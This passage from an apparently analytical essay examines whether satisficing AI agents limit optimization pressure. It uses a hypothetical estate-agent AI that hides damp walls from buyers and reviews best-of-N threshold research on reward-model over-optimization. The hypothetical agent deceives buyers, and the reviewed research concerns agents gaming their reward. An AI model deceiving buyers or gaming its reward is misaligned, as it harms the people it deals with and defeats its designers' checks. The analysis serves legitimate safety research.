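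| Cost per plan | Optimal threshold | Limit (1/p) | Shift | Most choices that could hide the damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $18,300 | 8 | 3.0 bits | 0.8% |
| $50 | $27,500 | 80 | 6.3 bits | 8% |
| $5 | $36,700 | 800 | 9.6 bits | 80% |

At $4 per plan, the maximum reaches 100 percent and the limit no longer rules anything out. An agent that kept the $18,300 threshold would have a limit of 8 regardless of the cost per plan.

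This calculation combines the search model with the limit on harm. It is only an illustration, because the 0.1 percent figure is invented and the exponential distribution of scores is assumed. How fast pressure grows as the cost per plan, c, falls depends on how common very high scores are. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is measured in the same units, the optimal threshold is 1 − √(2c), so p is √(2c). Cutting c by a factor of 100 then raises the limit only tenfold. With a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, which has many extremely high scores, the same cut raises it 10,000-fold.

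### Where the limit fails

The limit is relative to the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if plans drawn from that distribution are fairly safe. Suppose the agent draws its plans from a language model that developers have already trained to get high prices, and 5 percent of that model's plans hide the damp. An agent with a limit of 8 could then hide it 40 percent of the time. Training made dishonest plans 50 times as common as they are among estate agents' plans, and selection could multiply that by eight. A programmer who looked only at the threshold would miss the pressure from training, which is most of the total.

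Even plans that nobody has optimized can be dangerous. If one estate agent in five hides damp walls, a limit of eight times the ordinary rate rules nothing out, because eight times one in five is more than 100%. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe, the same limit allows eight in a million, which may still be too many.

A threshold that keeps rising also removes the protection. Suppose an AI raised its aspiration level after easy successes, as Simon's agent does, and this halved the share of acceptable plans each month. Its limit would rise from 8 to 1,024 in seven months, and by then all its choices could be dishonest.

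The limit also applies to one decision at a time. If an agent hides damp in 0.8 percent of sales and handles 1,000 sales, it will almost certainly hide damp at least once. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

A long task makes the problem worse if the agent selects separately at every step. With a limit of 8 at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions could become 8<sup>10</sup>, or about a billion, times as common as in the base distribution. Choosing among complete plans would keep the overall limit at 8. But the number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of situations they have to cover, so searching a large share of them soon becomes impractical, as the SatisfIA project on aspiration-based agents points out.

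### Thresholds in language models

Researchers have mostly used thresholds in language models to save computing power. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response as a box in Weitzman's problem. Their program estimates the distribution of scores as responses come in, calculates a reservation value from it, and stops once a response reaches that value. In another version, the user sets the target quality directly. They tested the method on 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model. With demanding targets, the second version needed 15 to 35 percent fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same quality.

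The same reward model both selected the responses and measured their quality, so the experiment couldn't detect harms that the reward model misses. Reaching the same score with fewer responses isn't evidence of less harm either.

However, the version that derives its threshold from costs has a built-in limit. It gives full marks to any response in the top 1 percent, so once it has found one, further searching can't raise the score. If it estimates that top 1 percent correctly, 1/p can't exceed 100, however far the cost of a response falls. A cost-based threshold can therefore remain safe as costs fall if the programmers also cap the score.

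*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) compares four earlier methods of deciding when to stop. One fixes its threshold in advance, and the other three, including Kalayci and colleagues' method, keep recalculating theirs from a cost. The paper's own method draws a first batch of responses, times it, and may then draw a second. It accepts lower scores when the first batch was slow, so it selects more strictly when the server is quiet than when it is busy. In simulations, it matched best-of-N's scores at a lower combined cost in responses and waiting time. It draws at most two batches, and their maximum combined size also limits how common a harm can become.

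In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade and colleagues (2025) made language model responses as helpful as possible while requiring only a minimum harmlessness score. In a preliminary test, a reward model scored a small language model's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score further would gain little. On one dataset, their method did 22.3 percent better on helpfulness than one that maximized a weighted combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, measured by how often GPT-4 rated the responses at least as helpful as a baseline model's. The weighted method did better on harmlessness.

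The models in these tests had only about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4, not people, judged the responses. The minimum applies to the expected score, so individual responses can fall below it. The method still maximizes the helpfulness score, and only a penalty for departing from the original model limits the pressure on that score. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing reduces the damage from over-optimizing a reward model.

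Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that limiting pressure helps, although their method isn't satisficing in the narrow sense. They designed an alternative to best-of-N that stops pushing up the reward model's score once it reaches a point that depends on a setting the user chooses. On the school maths problems, its accuracy did not fall as the number of responses grew, and they proved that it avoids this kind of deterioration in general. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead corrects the score by marking down responses unlike the model's typical ones.

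Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that limits like these could help because an agent should need more optimization pressure to discover a way of gaming its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers want. But DeepMind's researchers don't expect the safety benefit to justify the lost performance, since such limits make the agent worse at planning and acting in every task. They add that most of these methods remain untested in frontier systems.

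### Does the argument work?

As the house seller's case showed, satisficing is optimal once we count the costs only if the threshold is the right one.

Whether AI satisficers satisfice in the optimal sense depends on how their programmers set the threshold. An agent that counts search costs does if its estimates are right, while an agent with a fixed threshold may do so only by coincidence. A fixed threshold of $18,300 can be described as optimal for an agent that pays $500 per plan, but that description can't make the agent search any harder. If the real cost falls to $5, an optimizer will raise its threshold to $36,700, and the agent with the fixed threshold won't.

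Even if an AI satisficer is optimal in this sense, it exerts only as much optimization pressure as an optimizer with the same costs. At $500 per plan, that optimizer looks at eight plans on average and makes any given harm at most eight times as common. A maximizer that searched every possible plan would have no such limit. The argument seems alarming because "an optimizer" could mean either one, but its premises support only the comparison with the optimizer that has the same costs.

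The argument identifies a real danger in thresholds that change with computing costs, since an agent that applies little optimization pressure today may apply much more when computing is cheaper. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the seller forgoes more money as costs fall. At $5 per plan, an agent that keeps the $18,300 threshold nets the seller about $14,400 less than one that uses the optimal threshold. In the worst case, though, it hides the damp in 0.8 percent of sales instead of 80 percent. If hiding the damp does more than about $18,000 of damage each time, the fixed threshold is better in that worst case. A programmer who sets the threshold by this calculation weighs costs and benefits much as an optimizer would, but the agent only has to check whether each plan reaches $18,300.
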